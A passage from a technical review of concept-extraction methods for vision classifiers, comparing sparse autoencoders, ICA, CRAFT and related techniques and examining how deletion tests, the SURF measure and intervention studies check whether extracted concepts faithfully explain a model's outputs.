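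They adapted two older theorems, for PCA and for independent component analysis (ICA), and proved two new ones:

| Method | What it assumes about the components | What it assumes about the network |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | They are uncorrelated and vary by different amounts | It encodes them in perpendicular directions |
| ICA | They are statistically independent, and at most one has a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution | It encodes them in any distinct directions, none a mixture of the others |
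| Disjoint mechanisms | Each one affects different pixels | As for ICA, and it ignores changes that no component could cause |
| Independent mechanisms | Their effects on the pixels are perpendicular, and the relative strength of these effects varies between images | The same as for disjoint mechanisms |

If the amounts of grass and fur vary independently, each between zero and some maximum, the activations fill a parallelogram whose sides run along the two true atoms. Reading the same activations with (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives correlated codes, because more fur raises both numbers. Only the true pair gives independent codes, so ICA can find it by searching for independence. This fails when the amounts are Gaussian, because the activations then form an elliptical cloud with no edges, and many pairs of directions give independent codes.

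ICA's guarantee also fails when the true amounts of two concepts are correlated, as they are if dogs usually stand on lawns. Searching for independent codes then moves the atoms away from the true concepts. This is a problem for debugging, because a spurious signal is by definition correlated with something else. In Leemann and colleagues' example, a standard image classifier mistakes a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most of the jack-o'-lanterns in its training data have dark backgrounds. An engineer needs separate atoms for "darkness" and "jack-o'-lantern" to see this, but ICA is not guaranteed to separate them because they are correlated.

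The two new criteria use pixels instead of statistics. Under disjoint mechanisms, two components may never affect the same pixel in the same image, though the pixels each affects may differ from image to image. For example, small changes in wing colour and leg colour alter only wing pixels and leg pixels, respectively. The algorithm computes how sensitive each candidate concept is to every pixel, and adjusts the directions until different concepts respond to different pixels. Leemann and colleagues prove that the resulting directions match the components, however strongly the components are correlated.

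Grass and fur fit this assumption because they occupy different parts of the picture, but the fur's colour and texture violate it because they affect the same pixels. The independent-mechanism criterion can handle some such overlaps, since it requires only that the pixel changes be perpendicular, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products add up to zero. The extra condition about relative strength rules out cases such as a sky made of "left sky" and "right sky" components that always affect the image equally, because "upper sky" and "lower sky" would explain such images just as well.

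Leemann and colleagues first tested the criteria on drawings of coloured bars, using encoders built to satisfy the assumptions about the network. Each criterion recovered the components perfectly on the drawings that met its conditions and failed on the others. They then trained real networks on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes and scored recovery from 0 to 1, where 1 means each extracted direction predicts exactly one component and vice versa. For image-compressing networks with correlated components, one of the two new methods scored highest in 11 of 12 cases.

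The classifier results are more relevant here, and they are weaker. With uncorrelated components, ICA scored 0.65 and the disjoint-mechanism method only 0.37. When the floor and background colours were moderately correlated, ICA fell to 0.31. The disjoint-mechanism method scored 0.39, the best result of any method under that correlation but still far from recovery. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most real images don't strictly satisfy their assumptions.

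The theorems allow at most as many concepts as the layer has dimensions, so they don't cover an SAE with 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions. They also assume that the network keeps every component of the images separate, which is why they can treat those components as the network's features. If a network has merged the hospital tag and the grain of the portable scanner into one direction, a dictionary that separates them misdescribes the network, even though it describes the X-rays correctly.

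### Tests with planted features

Researchers have mostly tested large dictionaries in experiments where they choose the true features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active atoms, which nobody knows for a real network.

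When every feature was equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active atoms per activation, which makes training less likely to find other solutions.

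They then made the frequencies more realistic, ranging from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types now explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common. A rare feature such as a hospital tag would probably be missed.

The experiment shows that a good reconstruction isn't evidence that an SAE has found the right atoms. It is weaker evidence about how many of a real network's features an SAE finds, because those features are unlikely to be independent random directions. Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations between features to make recovery harder, and they also ran the four SAE types on a benchmark with correlated features. TopK again came closest to the true features, but its lead in their main experiment did not carry over to real language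 models, where partly random versions of TopK remained competitive.

### Collages and classifier weights

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues planted the concepts in the images instead, and passed them through real vision models. They made twelve datasets of 2,000 collages, each showing four different objects, such as types of gem, from a set of 9 to 20. The dictionary had as many atoms as the set had objects. For each object, they picked the atom and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in the collage.

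TopK SAEs had an average accuracy of 0.81 on DINOv2 and 0.83 on another vision transformer. ICA did about as well, and k-means scored 0.77 on both. The archetypal SAEs, which build their atoms from averages of real activations, scored between 0.94 and 0.96 on all four models tested. Because each object is missing from most collages, always answering "absent" is right 56 percent of the time with nine objects and 80 percent with 20. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary SAEs learned rather little about which objects were present, while the archetypal ones learned a lot.

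It is less clear why the archetypal SAEs did so well, because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of starting atoms at cluster centres from the effect of restricting where they can go. The restriction also assumes that averages of the data can isolate each concept. If every photograph of a dog also contains grass, so does every average of those photographs, and none gives pure fur. The relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages, but they might not be enough to isolate the fur. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, add that collages are visually simple, which may limit what can be learned from them about larger dictionaries.

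Fel and colleagues' other test compares the atoms with the weights of the network's last layer, which are directions the network certainly has. For each class, they find the atom with the highest cosine similarity to the class weights, then average these similarities over classes. A score near zero would be a bad sign, because the atoms would have almost no effect on any class. With 32,000 atoms, TopK SAEs scored 0.17 on the convolutional network ConvNeXt and 0.31 on ResNet50, while the best relaxed archetypal SAEs scored 0.56 and 0.62.

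A high score is harder to interpret. The dog class in the example has weights (0.5, 1), which have a similarity of 0.98 with fur and 0.45 with grass. An atom pointing exactly along the weights would score 1, but it would only mean "dog", and an engineer already knows that the classifier has a direction for dogs. Class weights combine the evidence for a class, and a dictionary is meant to separate that evidence. The test may also favour archetypal atoms because training tends to align a class's weights with the average activation of its images, and cluster centres are likely to resemble such averages.

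### Trained dictionaries against random ones

If a dictionary contains features the network learned, it should do clearly better than one made of random directions. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with one part fixed, or nearly fixed, at its random starting values. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B.

| | Fully trained | Atoms kept near random start | Atoms fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
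|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Predicting a concept from one atom | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose atoms stayed near their random starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained one. To produce these scores, a language model described each atom and used the description to predict where the atom would be active. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard measures can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features. They found similar patterns in another layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B.

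The random versions "nearly matched" the trained SAE only if we take the best one for each measure, since none of them matched it on everything. Across all the settings with repeated runs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. The limit on the near-random atoms is also fairly loose. They must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting direction. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but an atom that starts there can stay within the limit and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Their success may therefore partly reflect learning. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the prediction score to 0.64, which is still surprisingly good for atoms so close to random.

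The vision comparison was limited to inspecting example images by eye, using trained and random SAEs on four layers of CLIP. In two of the layers, some atoms from the trained SAEs showed clearer concepts, but many in the other two remained ambiguous.

### Checking atoms against bird annotations

For a proper test in vision, Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 using bird photographs that people had annotated with 312 attributes, such as "striped breast" or "cone-shaped bill". For each attribute, they searched for the atom, or group of up to three atoms, whose activity best matched the annotations. A larger dictionary will contain more matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

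A match could still be a coincidence, for example if an atom responds to a background that one species prefers. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They checked the results and kept 2,933 image pairs. After the edit, atoms that encode the new attribute should switch on, and atoms that encode the old one should switch off.

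The trained SAEs clearly beat the untrained one on both tests, and on the edited pairs the untrained SAE scored close to zero. Three existing measures of SAE quality did not reliably distinguish trained from untrained SAEs, and one gave the untrained SAE a higher score. The trained SAEs' advantage doesn't contradict the language-model results, because Klotz and colleagues trained no part of their baseline, while Korznikov and colleagues trained much of theirs. Training a vision SAE seems to find something real, but it is unclear how much of this a partly random SAE would also find.

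All the SAEs matched the annotations much less closely than linear classifiers trained on the labels did, so the networks encode attributes that the dictionaries fail to isolate. More atoms didn't reliably help. For TopK SAEs on CLIP, the match with the bird annotations improved up to 2,048 atoms, but the score on edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches seem to have reflected correlations in the photographs.

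Some atoms responded to something other than the concept they were matched to. None of the four images that most activated the atoms matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with purple underparts. Klotz and colleagues think there were too few examples of this rare attribute for the SAE to learn an atom for it. The atoms matched to "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds wherever the orange was. In a parallel test on everyday photographs, an atom matched to "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball.

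This test measures agreement with concepts that people chose to annotate. A network may use a feature that nobody has a word for, and an atom that captures it perfectly would match no annotation. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the atoms aren't the network's own. A high score on the edited pairs is better evidence, because it requires the atoms to respond when only the attribute changes.

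### Atoms that cancel each other

A dictionary can also misdescribe a network when its atoms combine. Suppose it contains the atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a code of 1. Their sum is (1.2, 0), the same activation as a bare lawn with 1.2 units of grass. With the dog weights, the first atom contributes 1.1 to the dog score and the second −0.5. An explanation would list strong evidence for a dog, named "fur", and weaker evidence against it, although the picture contains only grass, which contributes 0.6.

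Fel and colleagues call this negative interference, and measure it by how often two atoms are active together while pointing in partly opposite directions. On DINOv2, a TopK SAE scored 136 and the relaxed archetypal SAE 0.01, in units that have no meaning of their own. Some of the difference probably follows from how the archetypal atoms are built, because averages of activations that share a large common component seldom point in opposite directions.

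The archetypal dictionary has the reverse problem. Its two most similar atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE. The encoder can divide a code between two almost identical atoms in nearly any proportion without affecting the reconstruction, so the credit each one gets is arbitrary.

### One object, several atoms

Vision SAEs usually process each image patch separately. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) show in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this amounts to assuming that the concepts in neighbouring patches are independent. Shuffling all the patches of an image would not change the value of the training objective. But objects and surfaces extend over many patches, and in DINOv2 a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same image do.

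SAEs often split a lawn among several atoms that each cover scattered bits of it, because the objective doesn't favour a single atom that covers the whole lawn. An atom named "grass" may then be inactive in parts of the lawn where another atom is active instead. An engineer who adds up the contribution of the "grass" atom would underestimate how much the classifier relies on grass.

Mencattini and colleagues' remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts. The encoder first predicts a smooth part using only the neighbouring patches. A second, local part then captures what the smooth part misses, such as edges and small objects. Training penalises differences between the smooth codes of neighbouring patches and encourages the local codes to vary from patch to patch.

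Spatial-SAE was first tested on artificial data with planted concepts, designed to have both smooth and local structure. Averaged over four types of SAE, it identified where the concepts were active better than the standard version in 96 percent of matched comparisons. A test on real DINOv2 activations compared the best atom for each annotated object class with a linear classifier trained for that class. For TopK SAEs, the atoms' performance relative to the classifier rose from 57.5 percent with the standard version to 65.4 percent with Spatial-SAE, and a language model that didn't know which method had produced an atom rated Spatial-SAE's atoms as more coherent.

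However, the method reconstructs less accurately than a standard SAE, especially in fine detail. Its R² was lower by 0.11 for the smoothest patterns and by 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that concepts do not occur at this fine scale. That may be true of lawns and ceilings, but a hospital tag that fills one or two patches is fine detail, so the method needs a separate test before anyone uses it to look for small faults.

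### Concepts with more than one dimension

All the methods so far treat a concept as a single direction, but some concepts have a structure that a single direction cannot represent. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study concepts whose activations lie on a manifold, which here means a curved, low-dimensional shape. They found smooth manifolds for days of the week, temperatures and colours in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations along these manifolds, the model's answers also changed smoothly.

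An SAE can "capture" such a shape with a small, fixed group of atoms that spans the space around it, or "tile" it with atoms that each respond to one stretch, such as the reds or the blues. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs mostly do something in between, representing the shape with many overlapping atoms, far more than the shape has dimensions. They call this dilution. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best with about four active atoms, and allowing more led to dilution.

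If a concept is a circle, the plane that contains it is the network's own, but the extraction method chooses the axes within that plane. Four atoms at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can reproduce every point on the circle with non-negative codes, and so can four atoms at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The stability between the two sets is only 0.71, even though neither is more correct. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the disagreement between SAE runs.

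They also prove that an ideal sparse method would capture a shape if the reconstruction is accurate, some small group of atoms spans the right space, and no two atoms in the dictionary are too similar. For a shape that lies in a plane, the similarity must stay below one third. Grass and fur have a similarity of 0.6, and the most similar atoms in Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionaries were also well above the limit. The guarantee no longer applies above that limit, though the method may still capture the shape.

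One remedy, used by Bhalla and colleagues, is to keep the SAE and group its atoms afterwards by modelling which ones tend to be active together and which exclude each other. On the language model, this separated the atoms for colours from those for temperatures, but comparing the atoms' directions didn't. They regard the method as a workaround because atoms that respond to several concepts blur the groups. They did not test it on a vision model.

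*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) changes the dictionary with a block-sparse method, which learns blocks of several directions and limits how many blocks can be active at once. Within an active block, the codes can take any values, including negative ones, so the block can represent a position on a curved shape. In artificial data built from known shapes, single blocks reproduced between 93 and 97 percent of each shape's variation, compared with about 53 percent for a TopK SAE. This test favoured the block-sparse method because the data followed the model that the method assumes.

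On DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2, the blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the concepts typically had two to four dimensions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues also identified blocks for lighting and shadows. In InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, they found that a well-known set of curve-detecting neurons reads from a single continuous shape. These results suggest that vision models have concepts with several dimensions, but there is no list of true shapes for either network against which to check the blocks.

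Blocks also make the division of credit less ambiguous. A block's contribution to a class score is the same whichever axes describe it, so if one block contained both grass and fur, its contribution would be 2.7 under either of the two dictionaries above. But an engineer could not tell from that total whether the classifier relies on the lawn or on the dog.

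## Whether the classifier uses the concepts it is said to use

Even if the hospital tag has its own atom and every extraction returns it, the classifier may reach its diagnosis without it. Someone who says that the classifier "uses" the tag may be making any of three claims:

1. An analyst can tell from the activations whether the tag is in the image.
2. Removing the tag changes the output.
3. The explanation as a whole reproduces the output, so that a person who had only the codes and the importances could work out the class scores.

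A concept can be active in an image without having much effect on the classifier's output. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted 16 concepts from a network that labels faces in videos as real or fake. One concept, which covers background, hair and clothing, is active in every image, but pushing activations along it barely changes the output. Its sensitivity is −0.13 for "real" and 0.03 for "fake" on a scale from −1 to 1. Another concept has a sensitivity of 0.98 for "real" but is active in 0.0 percent of the images, so it can't explain the network's predictions on them.

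Reading a concept and changing it also require different directions. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas call these the decoding and encoding directions in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025). In the two-neuron example, the atoms grass = (1, 0) and fur = (0.6, 0.8) are encoding directions, because one more unit of grass adds (1, 0) to the activation. The decoding direction for grass is (1, −0.75), because its dot product is 1 with the grass atom and 0 with the fur atom. For the dog on the lawn, whose activation is (2.2, 1.6), the dot product is 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1, which is the correct code for grass.

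The dog class has weights (0.5, 1), so a step along the grass atom raises the dog score by 0.5. A step along the reading direction changes it by 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, because that step adds grass but also removes fur. An analyst who tested the reading direction would wrongly conclude that grass lowers the dog score. TCAV is open to this error because a CAV comes from a classifier trained to detect a concept and is therefore a reading direction.

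### How a deletion test works

Most papers on concept extraction support the second claim with a deletion test. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, ran a typical one on 500 photographs from ten classes:

1. Rank the concepts in an image by their importance for the predicted class.
2. Remove the most important one and run the altered image through the network.
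3. Record whether the prediction is still correct.
4. Remove the next concept as well, and continue down the list.
5. Average over all images and plot accuracy against the share of the picture removed.

If the ranking is right, removing the most important concepts first should make accuracy fall steeply at the start. An insertion test instead starts from an empty image and adds the most important concepts first.

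The first problem is that researchers don't agree on how to delete a concept. ACE paints the region grey, while MCD fills it in from its surroundings. CRAFT leaves the pixels alone, sets the concept's code to zero and rebuilds the activation. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, make the smallest change to the activation after which it has no component along the concept's direction. For an activation h and an atom v of length 1, the result is h − (v · h)v. Here are three ways to delete fur from the photograph of the dog on the lawn, which has the activation (2.2, 1.6) and a dog score of 2.7:

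| Deletion | New activation | Dog score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the fur code from 2 to 0 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Subtract everything along the fur atom | (0.64, −0.48) | −0.16 | 2.86 |
| Change the fur code to a typical value, say 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The second deletion also removes some of the grass, because the grass and fur directions are not perpendicular. The third measures how the score would differ if the dog had an ordinary amount of fur, which may be the more sensible comparison. If a paper reports only "the drop after removing fur", that could be any of these numbers.

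The second problem is that deleting a concept can produce activations unlike those the network normally processes. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, so they would never produce (0.64, −0.48). This does little harm at the last layer, where only a weighted sum remains. At earlier layers the network may respond erratically, in which case the drop in the score partly measures how unusual the activation was. *FaCT* (2025) includes a deletion test at early layers that leaves a few "always-on" concepts in place. Removing a concept present in every image would probably take any activation out of its normal range.

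Removing pixels causes the same problem. Grobrügge and colleagues point out that many fill-in colours are not neutral to a network, and that the outline of a removed object can reveal what it was. Their own method carries the mask through the layers of the network and discards values that depend only on the hidden region. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (D'Amicantonio and Bondarev, 2026) describes two older remedies. ROAR retrains the model on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then examines a different model from the one in use. ROAD fills in the missing pixels.

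Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider these problems serious enough to abandon deletion tests. They cite earlier work in which researchers changed how a model behaves on unnatural inputs, so that explanation methods no longer revealed its reliance on undesirable features. A company could do the same before an audit. But abandoning deletion tests seems too drastic for an engineer who has no reason to deceive herself, because she can correct for part of the disturbance by comparing the results with those of equally large but irrelevant deletions.

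### Predicting the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja test the third claim instead. They leave the image and the activation unchanged and ask whether the explanation is enough to predict the model's output. This requires a surrogate, a rule that turns the explanation into class scores. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, uses the simplest one available:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ zᵢₖ

Here ŷᵢ is the predicted score for class i, zᵢₖ is the code of the k-th atom in that class's explanation, and αᵢₖ is its importance. The surrogate multiplies each code by its importance and adds the results, which is roughly what a reader does when told "mostly fur, with a little grass". Kumar and Ahuja argue that a more complex surrogate would involve hidden computation that the reader can't do.

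They then measure two errors over all C classes and average each over the test images:

score error = (1/C) Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

The yᵢ are the model's real scores, and the pᵢ are the probabilities it derives from them. The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the share of probability the surrogate gives to the wrong classes. Kumar and Ahuja report both errors because each has a limitation. Probabilities emphasise the predicted class, while raw scores count every class equally but have no fixed scale.

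Suppose the only other class has weights (0.8, −0.6) and gives the dog photograph a score of 0.8. The correct importances for "dog" are 0.5 for grass and 1.1 for fur. If an explanation puts fur at 0.6, the surrogate's dog score is 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.7 instead of 2.7. "Dog" is still the top class, so a test that checks only the top class doesn't detect the error. But the probability of "dog" falls from 0.87 to 0.71, a probability error of 0.16.

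Kumar and Ahuja tested the measure by building explanations whose relative quality they knew in advance. The perfect explanation has one atom per class, which points in the direction of that class's weight vector and has the vector's length as its importance. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and after that the atoms too. They used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object.

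| Explanation | Same top class as the model | Score error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct atoms, random importances | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| Random atoms and importances | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |

The middle row shows why agreement on the top class is weak evidence. An explanation with made-up importances matches the model's top class 97.5 percent of the time, although its probabilities are almost entirely wrong.

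Two older measures failed the check. The measure published with ICE rebuilds the activation from the codes and feeds it to the model's own last layer. It does not use the importances, so it gave random ones a perfect score. The measure published with ConceptSHAP, another extraction method, trains a neural network of about a million parameters as its surrogate. It gave the fully random explanation 97.6 percent agreement and the perfect one 9 percent.

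SURF ranks the three explanations correctly, but its probability error is nearly the same in the last two rows. One likely reason is that a surrogate whose scores are all too small gives the 101 classes almost equal probabilities, whatever their order. An error near 0.88 on this network therefore means that the probabilities are useless, but it gives little indication of why.

### Seven methods compared

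Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class. The methods include CDISCO, which finds its atoms with singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, and HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues' version of MCD. The SAE had one dictionary of 505 atoms for all 101 classes, with five active at a time. The rank correlation measures how well the surrogate reproduces the model's ordering of all the classes, where 1 is perfect.

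| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 99.2% | 0.195 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 0.002 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the SAE misplaces about a fifth of the probability on average. CRAFT gives the right class nine times out of ten, but its probabilities are about as bad as a random explanation's.

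The SAE's lead was less clear on other networks. On VGG11, an older convolutional network, it again had the lowest probability error, but that error was 0.567, and its top class matched the network's only 62.4 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent for ICE. For a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, the SAE surrogate missed the model's output by 3.67 years on average, while the model misses the true age by 5.14 years.

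SURF and deletion tests can also rank methods differently. Grobrügge and colleagues used deletion to argue that HU-MCD is more faithful than MCD. Under SURF, HU-MCD is more faithful only when there are few concepts, and MCD overtakes it as the number grows. CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO and ConceptSHAP gained little from extra concepts or got worse on at least one of the errors.

The strength of the conclusion depends on how the test treats class-specific dictionaries. CRAFT builds a separate dictionary for each class, so to predict the "chair" score of a dog photograph, SURF has to represent the dog with atoms extracted from images of chairs. Kumar and Ahuja themselves give this as a main reason for the large errors. It also explains how CRAFT can get the top class right but the order of the other classes wrong, since each class's atoms presumably respond most strongly to images of that class.

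Whether it is fair to judge CRAFT on the scores of classes the network didn't predict depends on what the explanation is for. CRAFT is meant to explain why the network called a picture a rabbit, and it could still do that even if it explains the picture's "chair" score poorly. But an engineer who wants to know why the model diagnosed pneumonia rather than tuberculosis needs an explanation that gets both scores right.

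Another difficulty, which Kumar and Ahuja don't discuss, is the units of the importances. SURF treats an importance as the amount one unit of a concept adds to the score. For MCD, they compute it this way from the class weights. For CRAFT, they use its usual importances, which are shares of the variation in the output. If grass and fur vary independently and by equal amounts, fur accounts for 83 percent of the variation in the dog score and grass for 17 percent. The surrogate then gives 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 2 = 1.83 instead of 2.7, although the shares are correct. Some of CRAFT's probability error may come from this mismatch. However, a simple change of scale wouldn't explain CRAFT's low rank correlation of 0.068, because it would leave the ranking unchanged. A defender of SURF could also reply that these shares are the numbers users see.

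MCD also loses something when Kumar and Ahuja set its remainder (the part the named concepts don't cover) to zero. They do this because nobody can show the remainder to a user as a concept. This seems right for a test of explanations, but it means the 0.426 is not evidence of an error in MCD's arithmetic.

Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF works only at the last layer, because a concept's effect isn't constant at earlier layers. No comparable benchmark exists yet for dictionaries taken from the middle of a network. A low error also doesn't make an explanation useful, since each atom in the perfect explanation just stands for its class.

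### Adding the classifier to the extraction

If reconstruction alone doesn't preserve the output, one remedy is to make the extraction algorithm preserve it. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, add a second term to non-negative factorisation, which then minimises

½‖A − ZD‖² + λ × KL(p, p̂)

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. In the second term, p is the classifier's probabilities for the real activations and p̂ is its probabilities for the rebuilt activations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and p̂ are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts.

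Bhusal and colleagues found the problem in a ResNet-34. They took photographs that the network had classified correctly and replaced its activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. The network then recognised only 40 percent of the train pictures. For a breed of spaniel, the label stayed correct under both CRAFT and ICE, but the probabilities shifted considerably. FACE kept every label correct in this test.

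| Network and images | Method | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, ImageNet photographs | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet photographs | CRAFT | 0.400 | 0.646 |
| | FACE | 0.221 | 0.882 |

The deletion score is the area above the accuracy curve as the most important concepts are removed, so higher is better. On ResNet-34, FACE improved the divergence only slightly but improved the deletion score much more. A standard inequality converts the divergence into a limit on the probability error, and a divergence of 0.220 guarantees only that the average error is below about 0.33. Kumar and Ahuja did not include FACE in their benchmark.

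The two methods also give different explanations. For rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head first, while FACE ranks the fur on the body first. For people with grey hair, CRAFT highlights the hair and FACE highlights facial features. Bhusal and colleagues infer that the model relies on those features. This would be an important finding about a biased classifier, but confirming it requires a test outside the dictionary, such as changing the hair colour in the photographs.

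Training on faithfulness makes a faithfulness score less informative. The algorithm is optimised to produce a low divergence, so a low divergence on the images used for extraction shows mainly that the optimisation worked. A low divergence on new images is better evidence. The deletion score is more independent because it is not part of the objective, but it is still not neutral, since the extra term pushes the atoms towards directions that affect the output. Bhusal and colleagues also chose λ for a later experiment from a range where the deletion and insertion scores were high.

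In the two-class version of the dog example, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, 2.7 − 0.8 = 1.9. A dictionary with the single atom (0, 1) could give the photograph a code of 1.19, which produces scores of 1.19 and −0.71. The gap is still 1.9, so both probabilities are exactly right even though the explanation omits grass. The reconstruction term would penalise this, but the penalty matters less as λ grows. Far fewer wrong activations match every probability when there are a thousand classes, so the risk is greatest with only a few, such as the four in Bhusal and colleagues' experiment on celebrity faces, where FACE achieved its lowest divergence, 0.021.

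Bhusal and colleagues found that a small λ improved the deletion and insertion scores, but on the two datasets with many classes these scores fell sharply once λ passed about 1,000. They didn't test whether people still understand the resulting concepts.

D'Amicantonio and Bondarev found a similar danger in a study of six systems that detect crimes and accidents in surveillance video. They describe each video as a graph of people, actions and outcomes, and train a generator to rebuild the video's features from this graph. They then remove part of the graph, rebuild the features and measure the change in the system's score. They also tried training the generator to make the altered features differ from the originals. The score then tracked how far the features had moved rather than what had been removed, so the training had created the contrast that the test was supposed to measure.

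D'Amicantonio and Bondarev's final generator is trained only to reconstruct. With this generator, removing the outcomes changed all six systems' scores far more than removing the same number of random items, although both removals moved the features about as far. But the graph encoder is still trained for a contrast, and without that training the difference between targeted and random removal disappears. They present this training as the design choice that makes a targeted test possible, but some of the original worry remains.

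### Interventions with controls

To test the hospital tag properly, an engineer would use images that played no part in the extraction and change the tag and as little else as possible. She would predict which class scores should move and in which direction, then compare the result with the effect of an equally large, unrelated change. Two recent studies meet some of these requirements.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* examines a ConvNeXt classifier that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 percent accuracy. Its SAE has 8,192 atoms and reproduces 99.8 percent of the variation in the activations. The experiments use eight atoms, picked by hand because they looked interpretable, and the 50 image patches where each atom is most active. For each atom, one test blurs the part of the photograph where the atom is active, and a second sets the atom's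 code to zero without changing the pixels.

| Change | Drop in the correct class's score | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the atom's patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Set the atom's code to zero everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Set a random atom's code to zero everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The last two rows exclude the effect of passing the activations through the SAE. This is useful because an imperfect reconstruction can change the output even without any deletions.

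The atoms point to regions that affect the classifier's predictions, but deleting the atoms themselves has little effect. The clearest case is an atom that mostly responds to the fairings under an airliner's wing. Blurring its region changed 54 percent of the predictions, but deleting the atom lowered the correct class's score by only 0.012. An engineer who saw only the blurring result might have credited this atom with everything the classifier uses from that region.

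*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the gap to evidence that is spread over many atoms and regions. This could happen if, for example, a network answers "dog" whenever the dog score is above 0.4, and grass contributes 0.5 and fur 2.2. Either is enough, so deleting just one never changes the answer. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) formally defines two kinds of concept set for such cases. The first is a minimal set that guarantees the prediction if its concepts stay the same, and the second is a minimal set whose change is enough to alter the prediction. In the example, grass alone and fur alone are each a set of the first kind, and the two together form a set of the second kind. Searching for such sets takes a lot of computation because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially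 with the number of concepts.

The controls in the aircraft study could be stricter. A randomly chosen patch may show sky or runway, so the blurring test may partly compare aircraft with background. Blurring a different part of the same aircraft would be a better comparison. A random atom out of 8,192 is probably inactive in the image, so setting its code to zero would do nothing, which would explain the drop of 0.000. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a fairer control, removing the same number of random concepts as tested concepts and requiring that the random ones also contribute positively to the prediction. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev also check how far each deletion moves the features.

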